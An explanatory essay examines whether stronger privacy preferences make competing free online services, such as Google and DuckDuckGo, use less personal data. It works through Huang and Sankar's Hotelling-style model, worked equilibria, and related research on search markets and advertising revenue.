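# Do stronger privacy preferences make free online services use less personal data?

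## What free services earn from data, and the claim to be tested

Search engines, maps, email, social networks and many phone apps charge their users no money. The firms that provide these free services cover their costs with income from advertising, other uses of personal data or other sources. In 2019 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, described people as paying indirectly, by giving platforms their attention and personal data, which the platforms use to sell advertising.

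In *Market Segmentation for Privacy Differentiated "Free" Services*, Huang and Sankar (2016) built a mathematical model of competing free services and concluded that the services use less of consumers' data when consumers value privacy more. In their running example of web search, Google tracks searches and returns better results, while DuckDuckGo does not track them and may return worse ones.

### Where a search engine's money comes from

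A search engine sells space beside its results, and advertisers pay when somebody clicks. Its revenue therefore depends on the number of clicks and the price of each. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Google's paid clicks grew 8% and its cost per click grew 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.58 billion that quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that about half of this, $63.35 billion, came from search and some smaller lines of business that Alphabet counts with it.

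Some of that money depends on knowing who is searching. Targeted advertising uses a person's past activity to pick the ad. Google's *How personalized ads work* gives the example of somebody who has watched videos about the year's best new cars and may later see an ad for a new car. Untargeted advertising relies instead on context, such as the time of day or the words in the search box. A person looking for a plumber will see ads for local plumbers even if the search engine remembers nothing about them. Users who switch personalisation off still get ads, but these are chosen by context.

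The line between personalised and non-personalised ads is not sharp. Someone who searches for umbrellas soon after searching for patio furniture may see ads for patio umbrellas, and Google counts this as non-personalised even though it requires remembering the earlier search. The British regulator described the line as blurred, but DuckDuckGo disagreed and pointed to its own business as a contrast, according to the regulator's *Summary of responses to our consultation*.

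DuckDuckGo earns most of its revenue from ads that match the results page, such as car ads when someone searches for cars, as its *Private ads on our search engine* explains. It also sells a subscription that includes a private network connection and more advanced AI models. Both are sources of privacy-independent revenue (p), meaning income that does not depend on personal data. Hardware sales and Alphabet's cloud computing business, which brought in $30.71 billion in the same quarter, would also count.

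Ads shown to people who had opted out of behavioural advertising earned 52% less than ads shown to people who allowed it, according to research reviewed in *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026). Apple's tracking prompt, which makes apps ask permission before following a user across other companies' apps and websites, cut affected firms' revenue by 8% to 40%. But choosing ads by context alone also helps. It raised the click-through rate by 20.44% in *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), which covers 10.3 million ad impressions on a mobile network in a large Asian country. None of these figures comes from a search engine. Search engines probably lose less than most providers when they give up personal profiles, because a search query already reveals what the person wants.

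### What counts as using data

Data-use risk (ε) is how far a provider exploits a user's personal data, from not at all up to some maximum. Huang and Sankar, who call it privacy risk, treat it as a continuous scale but name some practices along it. With search examples added, they run roughly as follows:

- statistical use only, such as counting how many people searched for "flu" this week;
- tailored ads, which draw on one person's searches;
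- any use inside the firm, such as joining search records to records from its other services;
- any use at all, including sale to third parties.

DuckDuckGo uses relatively little personal data. It says it stores no personal identifiers, such as an IP address, with search terms, and relays requests to its partners so that they cannot connect a search to a person. However, a user who clicks on a Microsoft ad goes through Microsoft's advertising platform. Google uses more personal data, choosing ads based on searches and site visits. According to Google's *Ads that respect your privacy*, it does not use Gmail, Drive or Photos content for ads, does not tailor ads by health, race, religion or sexual orientation, and deletes activity data after 18 months by default. Google also promises never to sell personal information.

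That last promise is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy* (Bonatti, 2023) argues that large platforms very rarely sell data because it is a poor way to make money. A buyer can copy the data and resell it. Rival businesses with the same information about a customer undercut each other's prices, so each will pay less for that information. And a platform can hardly prove what the data is worth without giving it away. Selling advertisers access to the right people avoids these problems and lets the platform keep the data to itself. So a provider can exploit personal data heavily without selling any of it. A single number for risk is convenient, but it merges how long a firm keeps data, how sensitive the data is, and what the firm combines it with, all of which can vary separately.

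### Two shops on a street

Huang and Sankar's model adapts Hotelling's line, which Harold Hotelling devised in 1929 to study how sellers in different places compete. For example, suppose a street has an ice-cream shop at each end and customers living evenly along it. The ice creams are identical and cost nothing to make. A customer would pay $2 to avoid walking the whole street and $1 to avoid walking half of it. Everyone buys one ice cream, from whichever shop is cheaper once the walk is counted.

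Say shop A charges $2 and shop B charges $2.40. A customer who lives 60% of the way from A to B faces $2 plus $1.20 of walking at A, and $2.40 plus 80 cents at B. Both come to $3.20. This is the indifferent customer, and finding that person settles the whole market: everyone on A's side buys from A, which gets 60% of the trade. In general,

A's share = 1/2 + (B's price − A's price) / (2 × the cost of walking the whole street).

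*Competition, Privacy, and Multi-Homing* (Zogheib, 2023) applies the same line to two digital firms, and its formula reduces to this one when the firms' services are equally good.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The prices above are not an equilibrium, because shop B can earn more by cutting its price. At $2.40, it sells to 40 customers in every hundred and takes in $96. At $2 it would sell to 50 and take in $100, while at $1.80 it would sell to 55 and take in only $99. When both shops charge $2, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so prices stay there.

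Comparative statics means changing one feature of the model and working out how the equilibrium moves. If the walk costs $3 instead of $2, both shops charge $3 and still split the street evenly. When customers mind distance more, they pay higher prices, because each shop can count on the people who live nearby. So a stronger preference among customers changes what sellers do, but we have to work out the direction rather than guess it.

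If the shops also choose their locations before they set prices, each shop has to foresee how they will compete on price from each location. We can solve this by backward induction, which starts with the last choice. We first work out where customers buy for any given locations and prices, then the best prices for any given locations, and then the best locations. In Huang and Sankar's version, location on the line represents the level of data-use risk, and service quality (v), meaning how good the service is apart from privacy, replaces price. Providers choose their risk, then their quality, and users choose last.

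### The claim

Privacy valuation (t) is how much service quality consumers would give up to avoid one unit of unwanted data-use risk. If t doubles, a search engine must offer twice as much extra quality to make up for the same unwanted tracking. Privacy tolerance, by contrast, is the level of risk a consumer accepts. Two people with the same tolerance may still differ in how much they mind when a provider exceeds it.

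The claim is that if costs, other revenue and the spread of tolerance stay the same, a higher privacy valuation t lowers the data-use risk that competing free providers offer in equilibrium. Huang and Sankar write that a high value on privacy "leads to a lower use of private data by SPs" (service providers). This is a comparative-statics claim, so it compares two equilibria and doesn't cover how long a real market would take to move from one to the other, or whether it would get there.

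### Repositioning and switching

Users' data can become safer on average in two ways. A provider may change its own data-use risk, which is repositioning. Or users may move between providers whose risk stays the same, which is switching. Average data use is each provider's market share times its risk, added up:

average data use = n₁ε₁ + n₂ε₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the shares. Take two search engines and a scale of risk from 0 to 10.

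| Case | Engine A (share, risk) | Engine B (share, risk) | Average data use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20%, 2 | 80%, 8 | 6.8 |
| Switching only | 40%, 2 | 60%, 8 | 5.6 |
| Repositioning only | 20%, 2 | 80%, 6 | 5.2 |
| Switching and repositioning | 40%, 2 | 60%, 6 | 4.4 |
| Both engines cut risk, users drift to B | 5%, 1.5 | 95%, 7.5 | 7.2 |

Huang and Sankar's claim is about repositioning, which means services changing their own data practices. If DuckDuckGo gained users while neither company changed its practices, average data use would fall, but this would not support the claim. In the last row, both engines use less data than before, as the claim predicts, yet the average user is worse off because B's modest cut has removed some people's reason for avoiding it.

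A provider can also reposition itself to use more personal data. *Google Privacy Policy Updates*, a submission to the British authorities by Google's rival Oracle, reports that in June 2016 Google dropped a restriction on combining data from DoubleClick, its service for placing ads on other companies' websites, with data about people's activity on Google's own products. Users who had joined under the old policy then had a riskier provider, even though they had not switched.

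### What has to hold for the claim to work

For a stronger preference to reach a provider's decision, four things must be true:

1. Users can see which provider uses less of their data.
2. They care enough about the difference to give up some quality for it.
3. They can switch without much trouble.
4. The provider loses more from their leaving than it gains from the data.

The model assumes that users can clearly see the difference, because each provider advertises its risk and keeps to it. Real users can read a privacy policy but cannot see what happens on the servers. They also face a commitment problem, because a provider may be unable to bind itself to a privacy promise after users have joined, as the 2016 change illustrates.

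Surveys suggest that people care about privacy. In a 2019 Pew survey of 4,272 American adults, cited by Zogheib, 79% were concerned about how much data companies collect, and 52% said they had recently decided against using a product or service because of such concerns. People may act differently when privacy requires them to give something up. Changing search engines takes a moment, but persuading friends to change social networks takes far longer. Many people also use two services at once, which economists call multi-homing. Someone who uses DuckDuckGo only for medical questions does a few less searches on Google but remains a Google user.

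Suppose an engine earns $1 per user with targeting and 48 cents without it, as the 52% figure would imply. Giving up targeting then pays only if more than 52% of users would otherwise leave. If the engine would lose only 8% of its revenue per user, the low end of the range for Apple's prompt, the threshold falls to 8% of users. This calculation ignores what the engine saves by not processing the data, and a provider can also cut back a little instead of stopping. Still, the threshold varies greatly with how much of the revenue depends on personal data, so two providers facing the same users could sensibly make opposite choices.

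When nobody leaves a free service, market shares alone cannot show why. Web Policy's *Electronic Privacy and Economic Choice* (2013) points out that two economic explanations fit equally well. Users may value their privacy at less than the data earns, in which case the provider is right to carry on. Or they may value it at more, but transaction costs and weak competition keep them from leaving. Bonatti adds that users may not know how much data the platform collects.

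Different kinds of evidence therefore help test different links. Experiments can make the privacy difference plain and the alternative easy to choose, so they are the best test of whether people care and how much quality or money they will give up, but they seldom include a real provider that could respond. Privacy labels, consent prompts and new laws change what users can see or how easily they can refuse, so comparing behaviour before and after these changes tests those links directly, and sometimes the provider's reaction too. Comparisons across apps and websites test the end of the chain, whether providers with closer rivals or warier users take less data, but such providers also differ in many other ways. Market histories record both market shares and policy changes over the years, which makes it possible to distinguish switching from repositioning. Audits of AI assistants show what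 providers collect and pass on, and therefore whether the privacy differences users perceive are real.

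## A model in which stronger privacy preferences lower data use

In Huang and Sankar's model, two providers offer the same kind of free service and every user picks one of them. Provider 1, like DuckDuckGo, has a lower data-use risk than provider 2, like Google. Their risks are ε₁ and ε₂, and their service qualities are v₁ and v₂.

### What users want

Users differ in how much privacy risk they tolerate, from zero to ε̄, the highest tolerance in the population. A user's position on the line, x, is the share of people with the same or lower tolerance. A provider's position, x₁ or x₂, is the share of people whose tolerance is at or below the provider's risk. If tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 5, a user with a tolerance of 2 is at 0.4, and a provider with a risk of 4 is at 0.8.

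A user at x who chooses provider i gets a utility of

u = vᵢ + t(x − xᵢ)εᵢ.

The user gets the quality vᵢ, plus a bonus if the provider takes less data than the user tolerates, or minus a penalty if it takes more. The privacy valuation t converts the bonus or penalty into units of quality. Suppose t is 0.6. The user at 0.4 loses 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.96 with the provider whose risk is 4, but gains 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 with a provider whose risk is 1. The riskier provider therefore attracts this user only if its quality is at least 1.08 higher.

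The formula multiplies the mismatch by the risk itself, so a user's bonus is largest when the provider's risk is half the user's tolerance. Someone with a tolerance of 4 out of 5 gets the largest bonus from a provider with a risk of 2, and no bonus from a provider with a risk of 4 or zero. This conflicts with Huang and Sankar's own description, in which users always prefer the lower risk when quality is equal.

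The formula could be defended on the grounds that some data use is helpful, as when a search engine remembers which town somebody lives in, but Huang and Sankar do not make that argument. The formula is also hard to repair. If the bonus were simply t times the gap between tolerance and risk, tolerance would cancel out whenever a user compared the two providers, so everybody would make the same choice and one provider would get the whole market. The model can therefore divide the market only because of the feature that conflicts with its description. Because of that feature, a higher t not only makes intrusions hurt more but also makes data use within a person's tolerance more welcome.

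### What providers earn

Each provider's revenue per user is rε + p, where r is the income from one unit of risk and p is privacy-independent revenue. Its cost per user is cv + cλε, where c is the cost of one unit of quality and cλ is the cost of processing the data from one unit of risk. Subtracting cost from revenue gives

profit per user = cαε + p − cv, where α = r/c − λ.

The number α is the amount of quality a provider can pay for with the net income from one unit of risk. Huang and Sankar's numerical example sets c at 0.5, λ at 0.75 and r at 0.7. A unit of risk then brings in 0.7 and costs 0.375 to process. The remaining 0.325 pays for 0.65 units of quality, so α is 0.65.

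Everything that follows turns on the contest between α, the quality that data pays for, and t, the quality that users want in return.

### Solving the three stages backwards

Each provider knows the other's costs and revenues and can predict the later stages, so the solution starts with the users, who choose last.

**Users.** Everyone with a lower tolerance than the indifferent user goes to provider 1. With evenly spread tolerances, setting the two utilities equal gives

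provider 1's share = (ε₁ + ε₂)/ε̄ − (v₂ − v₁) / (t(ε₂ − ε₁)).

The second term matters most. If provider 2 raises its quality by one unit, it gains 1/(t(ε₂ − ε₁)) of the population. The same increase attracts fewer users when t is high or the providers' risks are far apart, because each provider then suits its own users much better than its rival does.

**Quality.** Better quality attracts users, but the provider has to pay for it for all the users it already has. Each provider raises quality until the two effects balance, which happens when

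profit per user = c × t × (ε₂ − ε₁) × the provider's share.

Both providers' conditions together determine a single pair of qualities for any pair of risks.

**Risk.** Substituting those qualities back into the profit formulas leaves profits that depend only on the two risks. Moving away from the rival loses some users but makes the contest over quality gentler. Writing Δp for p₂ − p₁, the difference in privacy-independent revenue, the equilibrium is

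ε₂* = ε̄α/(2t) + 5ε̄/8 − 2Δp/(3ct)

ε₁* = ε₂* − 3ε̄/4.

### Where the formula comes from

Nearly all of these expressions can be derived from the model of two shops on a street. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) refuted Hotelling's argument that the two sellers would crowd together in the middle. When the sellers are close together, either can undercut the other slightly and win every customer, so no pair of prices is stable. They then made the cost of walking grow with the square of the distance. With this change, stable prices always exist, and each seller earns more by moving away from the other.

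Huang and Sankar's users behave like people on this second street. A user's utility falls with the square of the distance between the provider's risk and the user's favourite risk. Each user's favourite risk is half the user's tolerance, so the favourites fill a street from 0 to ε̄/2. Scrimitore (2003) reports in *Symmetric and Asymmetric Equilibria in a Spatial Duopoly* that sellers who may set up beyond the ends of the street choose points a quarter of its length outside each end. Here those points are −ε̄/8 and 5ε̄/8, and the distance between them, 3ε̄/4, is the fixed gap in Huang and Sankar's solution.

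Risk cannot be negative, but data also earns money. A provider that spends its data income on quality can please a user more by taking more data than the user's favourite amount. The ideal excess is ε̄α/(2t), and both providers move up the scale by exactly this much. If t doubles, the excess halves. When the two providers have the same privacy-independent revenue, the whole mechanism behind the claim is that data funds the same amount of quality as before, but users now want more quality in return for it.

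### The sign of the effect

The slope of each provider's risk with respect to t is

dε*/dt = −(αε̄ − 4Δp/(3c)) / (2t²).

It is the same for both providers because the gap between them does not depend on t. Its sign seems ambiguous at first. If provider 2 had much more privacy-independent revenue than provider 1, the bracket could be negative, and a stronger preference for privacy would then raise both risks.

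But provider 1's risk cannot be below zero. Rearranging the solution gives

ε₁* = (αε̄ − 4Δp/(3c)) / (2t) − ε̄/8,

and this is zero or more only if the bracket is at least tε̄/4. So the bracket is positive, and a higher t lowers both risks wherever the equilibrium exists. The result does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers.

The same requirement also limits the size of the effect. Since provider 1 cannot go below zero, provider 2 is always at 3ε̄/4 or above. And since provider 2 cannot exceed ε̄, provider 1 is never above ε̄/4. In this equilibrium, a stronger preference can at most bring the high-risk provider down from ε̄ to 3ε̄/4 and the low-risk provider from ε̄/4 to zero, and even that requires t to triple. In the model, then, when users care more about privacy, Google uses somewhat less data but never a small amount.

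### A worked example

Huang and Sankar plot their results as curves. The numbers below come from putting their parameters into their formulas, with p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.8 and ε̄ = 5, and raising t from 0.6 to 0.8.

| | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, high-risk provider | 4.94 | 4.49 |
| Risk, low-risk provider | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| Quality, high-risk provider | 3.16 | 2.48 |
| Quality, low-risk provider | 0.98 | 0.31 |
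| Market share, high-risk provider | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Market share, low-risk provider | 26.3% | 32.2% |
| Profit, high-risk provider | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Profit, low-risk provider | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Average data use | 3.96 | 3.28 |

Average data use falls by 0.68. About two thirds of the fall comes from the two providers each cutting their risk by 0.45. The rest comes from the 5.9% of users who switch to a provider whose risk is 3.75 lower.

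Quality falls by 0.67 units at both providers. Reducing risk by 0.45 units removes the data income that paid for 0.30 units of quality. The providers keep what they spent on the other 0.37 units as profit, because better quality now attracts fewer users. An extra tenth of a unit of quality wins 4.4% of the population when t is 0.6, but only 3.3% when t is 0.8. The sellers in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model similarly raise their prices in proportion to the cost of walking.

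Data use falls in this model, as Huang and Sankar claim it would, but the change in services leaves users worse off. Even judged by their new, stronger privacy preferences, every user would be better off with the old pair of services than with the new pair, because the cut in quality outweighs the cut in risk.

### Minding more and tolerating less

People can become more protective of their privacy by minding unwanted data use more, which raises t, or by tolerating less of it, which lowers ε̄. Both changes reduce the two providers' risks in the example, but almost all their other effects differ.

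If t stays at 0.6 and ε̄ falls from 5 to 4, the high-risk provider's risk falls from 4.94 to 3.78 and the low-risk provider's from 1.19 to 0.78. Average data use falls to 3.17, a little further than it did when t rose. But the high-risk provider's market share now grows, from 73.7% to 79.6%. Both providers' profits fall, the low-risk provider's by more than half.

This is because market shares and profits depend on t and ε̄ only through their product, tε̄. A higher t increases the product and a lower ε̄ reduces it. When tolerances cover a narrower range, the providers' risks are closer together, so the providers have to compete harder on quality. In this example, the high-risk provider is better able to do so because it has more privacy-independent revenue. If both providers had the same amount of this revenue, each would keep half of the market regardless of t and ε̄.

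We therefore can't predict how market shares will move just from a survey showing that people have become more worried about privacy. People might give that answer because they mind intrusions more or because they have lowered their limits, and in the model these two changes move market share in opposite directions. So a privacy-friendly provider could lose users even as the population became more protective of its privacy.

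### When most people are in the middle

An even spread of tolerances makes the model easier to solve, but it assumes that extreme tolerances are as common as moderate ones. Huang and Sankar also try a bell curve centred on ε̄/2, with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 0 and ε̄. This case has no simple formula, so they have each provider in turn choose its best response to the other's risk until neither would gain by changing its own.

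The high-risk provider now stays at the maximum for every value of t tested. Only its rival responds, and less than before. The claim becomes much weaker when the worked example is solved again with the bell curve. When t rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the low-risk provider's risk falls from about 1.5 to 1.4, compared with a fall from 1.19 to 0.74 under even tolerances. Average data use still drops, from about 3.95 to 3.50, but roughly nine tenths of the drop comes from users switching to the low-risk provider. The high-risk provider's share falls from 70% to 58% while its practices stay the same. Its profit also falls, whereas it rose under even tolerances.

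Huang and Sankar attribute the result to the small number of people at the extremes, which makes both providers compete for the larger number in the middle. The result also depends on how they measure distance. A provider's position on the line is the share of people whose tolerance its risk meets or exceeds. Under a bell curve, very few people have tolerances between 4 and 5, so a provider that raises its risk from 4 to 5 hardly changes its position. For the median user, this increase is as bad as losing 1.3t units of quality if tolerances are spread evenly, but only 0.75t under the bell curve. At t = 0.8, the bell-curve loss is 0.6 units, less than the 0.65 units of quality that the extra data makes possible, so the high-risk provider has little reason to limit its risk.

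It is doubtful that people experience privacy loss this way, because the same amount of tracking would then bother someone more or less depending on how many other people accept it. Scrimitore finds that when distances along a street are absolute and customers are concentrated near the middle, both sellers move inwards and prices fall. If privacy tolerances followed a bell curve and distances were absolute, the high-risk provider might therefore choose less than the maximum risk, though Huang and Sankar do not examine this case.

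The choice of distribution matters for their claim. A stronger preference for privacy changes what both providers do if tolerances are spread evenly, but it mostly changes which provider people use if tolerances follow a bell curve, which is probably closer to a real population.

Huang and Sankar later shifted their emphasis in this direction. Arizona State University's *New research aims to curb the surge of consumer privacy violations* (2018) reports that GameSec, a conference on game theory and security, accepted the work. The abstract of the conference version says that caring more about privacy leads to a larger market share for the provider of untargeted services and "softened" competition between the providers. It no longer lists lower data use as a result. The solution is the same, and the original claim about data use still follows from it.

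Under even tolerances, a higher t lowers both risks wherever the equilibrium exists, but it raises the low-risk provider's share only if the other provider has more privacy-independent revenue. The new headline is in that respect less general than the old one. The conference version also adds a proof that the two providers never settle on the same risk. If they did, every user would choose the provider with the better quality, and the providers would keep raising quality until at least one earned nothing. The provider with at least as much privacy-independent revenue as the other could then do better by raising its risk and using the additional income.

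### Testing the assumptions

In the model, everyone must use one of the two providers, so users cannot leave when t rises and both providers cut quality. Real users can refuse a service, as Pew Research Center's *Half of Americans have decided not to use a product or service* reports, though giving up search engines altogether is much harder than giving up one app.

The assumption matters most for the least tolerant people. The low-risk provider offers a person with no tolerance a utility of 0.81 at t = 0.6 but only 0.23 at t = 0.8. The utility reaches zero at a slightly higher t, beyond which this person would rather use neither provider. Huang and Sankar therefore restrict t to between 0.58 and 0.85 in their example. Across that range, the high-risk provider's risk falls only from about 5 to 4.4. If people could leave, cutting quality would cost the providers more, so profits would probably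 rise less than the model predicts, and the low-risk provider would have another reason to reduce its risk.

If users could not see a provider's true risk, or the provider broke its promises, it could take more data without losing the users who would object.

The treatment of quality is more puzzling, because tracking improves Google's results in the running example but data has no effect on quality in the equations. The high-risk provider offers better quality only because it has more money to spend. An effect of data on quality is easy to add in the simplest case. If each unit of risk also improved the service by β units at no cost, α + β would replace α throughout the solution. Both providers would take more data, but a higher t would still reduce their risk, and by more than before.

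A harder case arises when one person's searches improve the results for everybody else. A provider that gains users then also gains quality, which leads more users to switch to it. To find out how much this matters, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small privacy-protective search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data from past searches that the algorithm could use. Human assessors rated the quality of the results without knowing which engine had produced them. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, but hardly improved them for popular queries, on which Cliqz was about as good as Google.

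Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found a much smaller effect for Microsoft's Bing. Using Bing's internal logs, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which users click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate speculative because it needs strong assumptions. The two findings are consistent, because each additional query improves a search engine less than the one before, and Bing already has far more queries than Cliqz had. A small entrant that promises privacy therefore starts with a disadvantage on rare queries, but this disadvantage shrinks as it grows.

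This does not show that good search needs a high data-use risk. Cliqz did not personalise its results. It was helped by counts of how many people had clicked on each result for a given query, which are near the bottom of the scale of risk. However, Klein and colleagues cite research in which Yahoo's search engine learned faster from its data when it could follow individual users.

In the model, quality also costs the same per user however many users a provider has. But a search engine builds one index of the web for all its users, and Allcott and colleagues name indexing as a possible source of economies of scale. A large provider can spread that expense over more users, which gives it an advantage in quality that the model leaves out.

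Finally, everybody in the model compares the two services and picks the better one. To test how people choose in practice, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States and recorded their searches. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% moved to Bing. In another group, they worsened Bing's results by reversing their order. Users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could not be distinguished from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. The researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and stay with whatever search engine they have. A provider can worsen its service to these users without losing them, and presumably it can take more of their data too.

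The experiment compared Bing with Google and did not vary privacy, so it tests how users respond to quality, not to privacy risk. Still, a $1 payment was enough to bring Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks. Many people are therefore close to indifferent between the two, and a modest privacy advantage might get them to switch to a rival if they noticed it.

DuckDuckGo has what Arizona State University calls a very limited market share, which leads Sankar to ask how much quality people will give up for privacy. Her model suggests a different explanation for the small share. Two providers with equal privacy-independent revenue split the market evenly, so a tiny share for the low-risk one means that its rival earns far more without using personal data. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that a rival may also be small because few people have ever tried it. Of the Google users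 who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to stay with it after the payments ended, and most of those who stayed said that it was better than they had expected.

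## Which provider moves when revenue does not depend on personal data

In the two-provider solution, revenue that does not depend on personal data affects risk only through the term −2Δp/(3ct), which is the same for both providers. Here Δp is the high-risk provider's revenue of this kind per user minus the low-risk provider's. Both Google and DuckDuckGo therefore take less data if Google earns more per user without using personal data, and more data if DuckDuckGo does. The second result is surprising because it means a private search engine would track its users more as its subscription income grew.

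### Why both providers move together

Income that does not depend on personal data pays for quality, and an extra unit of quality wins more users when the two providers' risk levels are close together. The provider with more of this income therefore gains by moving its risk level closer to its rival's, while the rival gains by moving further away. As a result, both providers cut their risk if the high-risk provider has more of this income, and both raise it if the low-risk provider has more.

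With Huang and Sankar's parameters and t = 0.7, raising the high-risk provider's other income from 0.8 to 0.9 per user leads both providers to reduce their risk. The high-risk provider's best reply to the low-risk provider's current risk of 0.93 is to cut its own from 4.68 to 4.53. The low-risk provider then does best by cutting its risk to 0.76. After a few smaller steps, they settle at 4.49 and 0.74, the same distance apart as before.

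| | Starting point | High-risk provider earns 0.1 more | Low-risk provider earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, high-risk provider | 4.68 | 4.49 | 4.88 |
| Risk, low-risk provider | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Quality, high-risk provider | 2.80 | 2.74 | 3.06 |
| Quality, low-risk provider | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Market share, high-risk provider | 70.3% | 75.4% | 65.2% |
| Average data use | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 |

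In the middle column, the high-risk provider has more money but offers slightly worse quality. It attracts users by taking less of their data.

### Why average data use stays the same

The last row of the table is not a coincidence. The high-risk provider's market share is

n₂ = 1/2 + 8Δp/(9ctε̄),

and the low-risk provider has the rest. When Δp rises by 0.1, both providers cut their risk by 0.19, but 5.1% of users move to a provider whose risk is 3.75 higher. The two effects cancel exactly, and the result is

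average data use = ε̄ × (1/4 + α/(2t)),

which does not contain p₁ or p₂ at all. Under even tolerances, then, other income changes how much data each provider takes and who uses which provider, but not how much data the average user gives up.

Raising t from 0.7 to 0.8 has the same effect on the two risks as giving the high-risk provider an extra 0.1 in revenue that does not depend on personal data. The providers' data practices alone would not show whether users had come to value privacy more or the high-risk provider had found another source of income. Market shares would, because the high-risk provider loses users when t rises.

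The effects cancel because tolerances are spread evenly. If tolerances instead follow Huang and Sankar's bell curve, the high-risk provider stays at the maximum risk. Solving the example again at t = 0.7 then gives an average risk of 3.70. An extra 0.1 of income for the high-risk provider raises the average to 3.78, because it gains users without cutting its risk. An extra 0.1 for the low-risk provider raises its risk from about 1.45 to 1.52, but the average falls to 3.62 because more people use that provider. Extra income can therefore make the low-risk provider less private and still reduce the total amount of data taken.

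### A weaker response to privacy preferences

A larger Δp also weakens each provider's response to a change in t. Under even tolerances, raising t from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts both risks by 0.19 if Δp is 0.4, but by only 0.15 if Δp is 0.6. When users care more about privacy, they respond less to quality, so the richer provider gains fewer users from its advantage and has less reason to stay close to its rival. This offsets part of the fall in both risks.

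Average data use falls by 0.29 in both cases. Repositioning accounts for a fraction 1 − 4Δp/(3cαε̄) of the fall, which is 67% when Δp is 0.4 and 51% when it is 0.6. Users switching to the low-risk provider account for the rest. With a larger income advantage, a stronger preference for privacy therefore changes market shares more and providers' behavior less.

The size of the advantage is limited. At t = 0.7, the conditions of Huang and Sankar's theorem allow Δp to reach 0.89, where the low-risk provider's risk hits zero. But above about 0.68, their solution is no longer an equilibrium, because the high-risk provider would earn more by cutting its risk to 2.3 and offering enough quality to take the whole market. At 0.68, the high-risk provider has about 85% of users, so in this example the model cannot explain a stable market in which the private provider has only a few per cent.

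### Does the provider with less other income have to move?

Under even tolerances, a higher privacy valuation makes both providers cut their risk by the same amount. Huang and Sankar write that it forces providers with smaller untargeted revenue to offer lower risk, which is true but omits the equal cut by the provider with larger untargeted revenue. When t rises from 0.7 to 0.8, each provider cuts its risk by 0.19. That is 21% of the low-risk provider's risk and 4% of the high-risk provider's, so the low-risk provider's change is more noticeable.

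The bell-curve case fits the statement better, since only the low-risk provider responds. But in the example that provider also has less other income, so either fact could explain why it moves. Swapping the two incomes shows that, in this case, position on the scale of risk determines which provider moves, not income. If the low-risk provider earns 0.8 per user and the high-risk provider 0.4, the high-risk provider still stays at the maximum, and the low-risk provider still cuts its risk, from about 1.86 to 1.76, as t rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

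### Three providers

Huang and Sankar could not solve the model by algebra for three providers, such as Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing, so they simulated it with t = 0.7, ε̄ = 5 and evenly distributed tolerances. The providers started with risks of 2.5, 3.33 and 3.75 and took turns responding, as in the bell-curve case.

The three providers' risk levels never settled. The two providers with lower risk kept undercutting each other's risk to take users. The provider with the most privacy-independent revenue took a high-risk position and concentrated on users who tolerate heavy data use. When the middle provider had more privacy-independent revenue, the high-risk provider chose a higher risk on average and the remaining provider chose a lower one. In the two-provider case, a provider also moves away from a rival with more of this revenue, but here the middle provider has a rival on each side, so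 the rivals move in opposite directions.

The simulation does not prove that no equilibrium exists, because providers taking turns can fail to reach one that does. It also used a single value of t, so it cannot show whether a stronger preference for privacy would lower data use with three providers. The claim that it would compares one equilibrium with another, so it has no clear meaning if there is no equilibrium. Real providers would probably not leapfrog each other this way, because rebuilding an advertising system takes much longer than changing a number in a simulation.

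### When data is worth more to one provider

Providers can also differ in how much they earn from data. Chellappa and Sin's *Competition for Information under Privacy Concerns* models two firms that offer free personalised services, such as browser toolbars, in return for information, which is their only source of income. A firm with its own advertising network earns more from each unit of information than one that carries other companies' ads.

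Each user benefits from personalisation, but the harm to their privacy grows at an increasing rate as they share more information, so each has an ideal amount to share. Let b be the highest ratio of personalisation benefit to privacy harm in the population. If everyone becomes more concerned about privacy, b falls. Like a fall in ε̄, this narrows the range of data collection that people accept. Unlike in Huang and Sankar's model, users can refuse both services.

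Write σ₁ for the value of a unit of information to the firm that earns less from it, and σ₂ for its value to the other. If the two values are far enough apart, the firms divide the market and collect

- low-value firm: bσ₁σ₂ / (4b(b + σ₂) + σ₁σ₂);
- high-value firm: 2b²σ₂ / (4b(b + σ₂) + σ₁σ₂).

A fall in b always makes the high-value firm collect less from each user. The low-value firm collects less only if σ₁σ₂ is greater than 4b². For example, if σ₁ is 0.5, σ₂ is 2, and b falls from 1 to 0.8, the high-value firm cuts its collection by 16%, but the low-value firm increases its collection by 4%. The high-value firm's cut is smaller than the 20% fall in b, so more of its users find it too intrusive and prefer the other firm. The low-value firm's larger market share makes it worthwhile to build more services, which need more data.

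If data is very valuable to both firms, each collects b/3, so both collect proportionally less when b falls. A third of people use neither firm. In *Competing for Information*, Chellappa, Sin and Jia added an earlier stage in which each firm decides whether users may turn off individual services. Both firms allow this when the value of data to each exceeds 10b. Greater concern about privacy then reduces data collection directly, because each user chooses how much to share.

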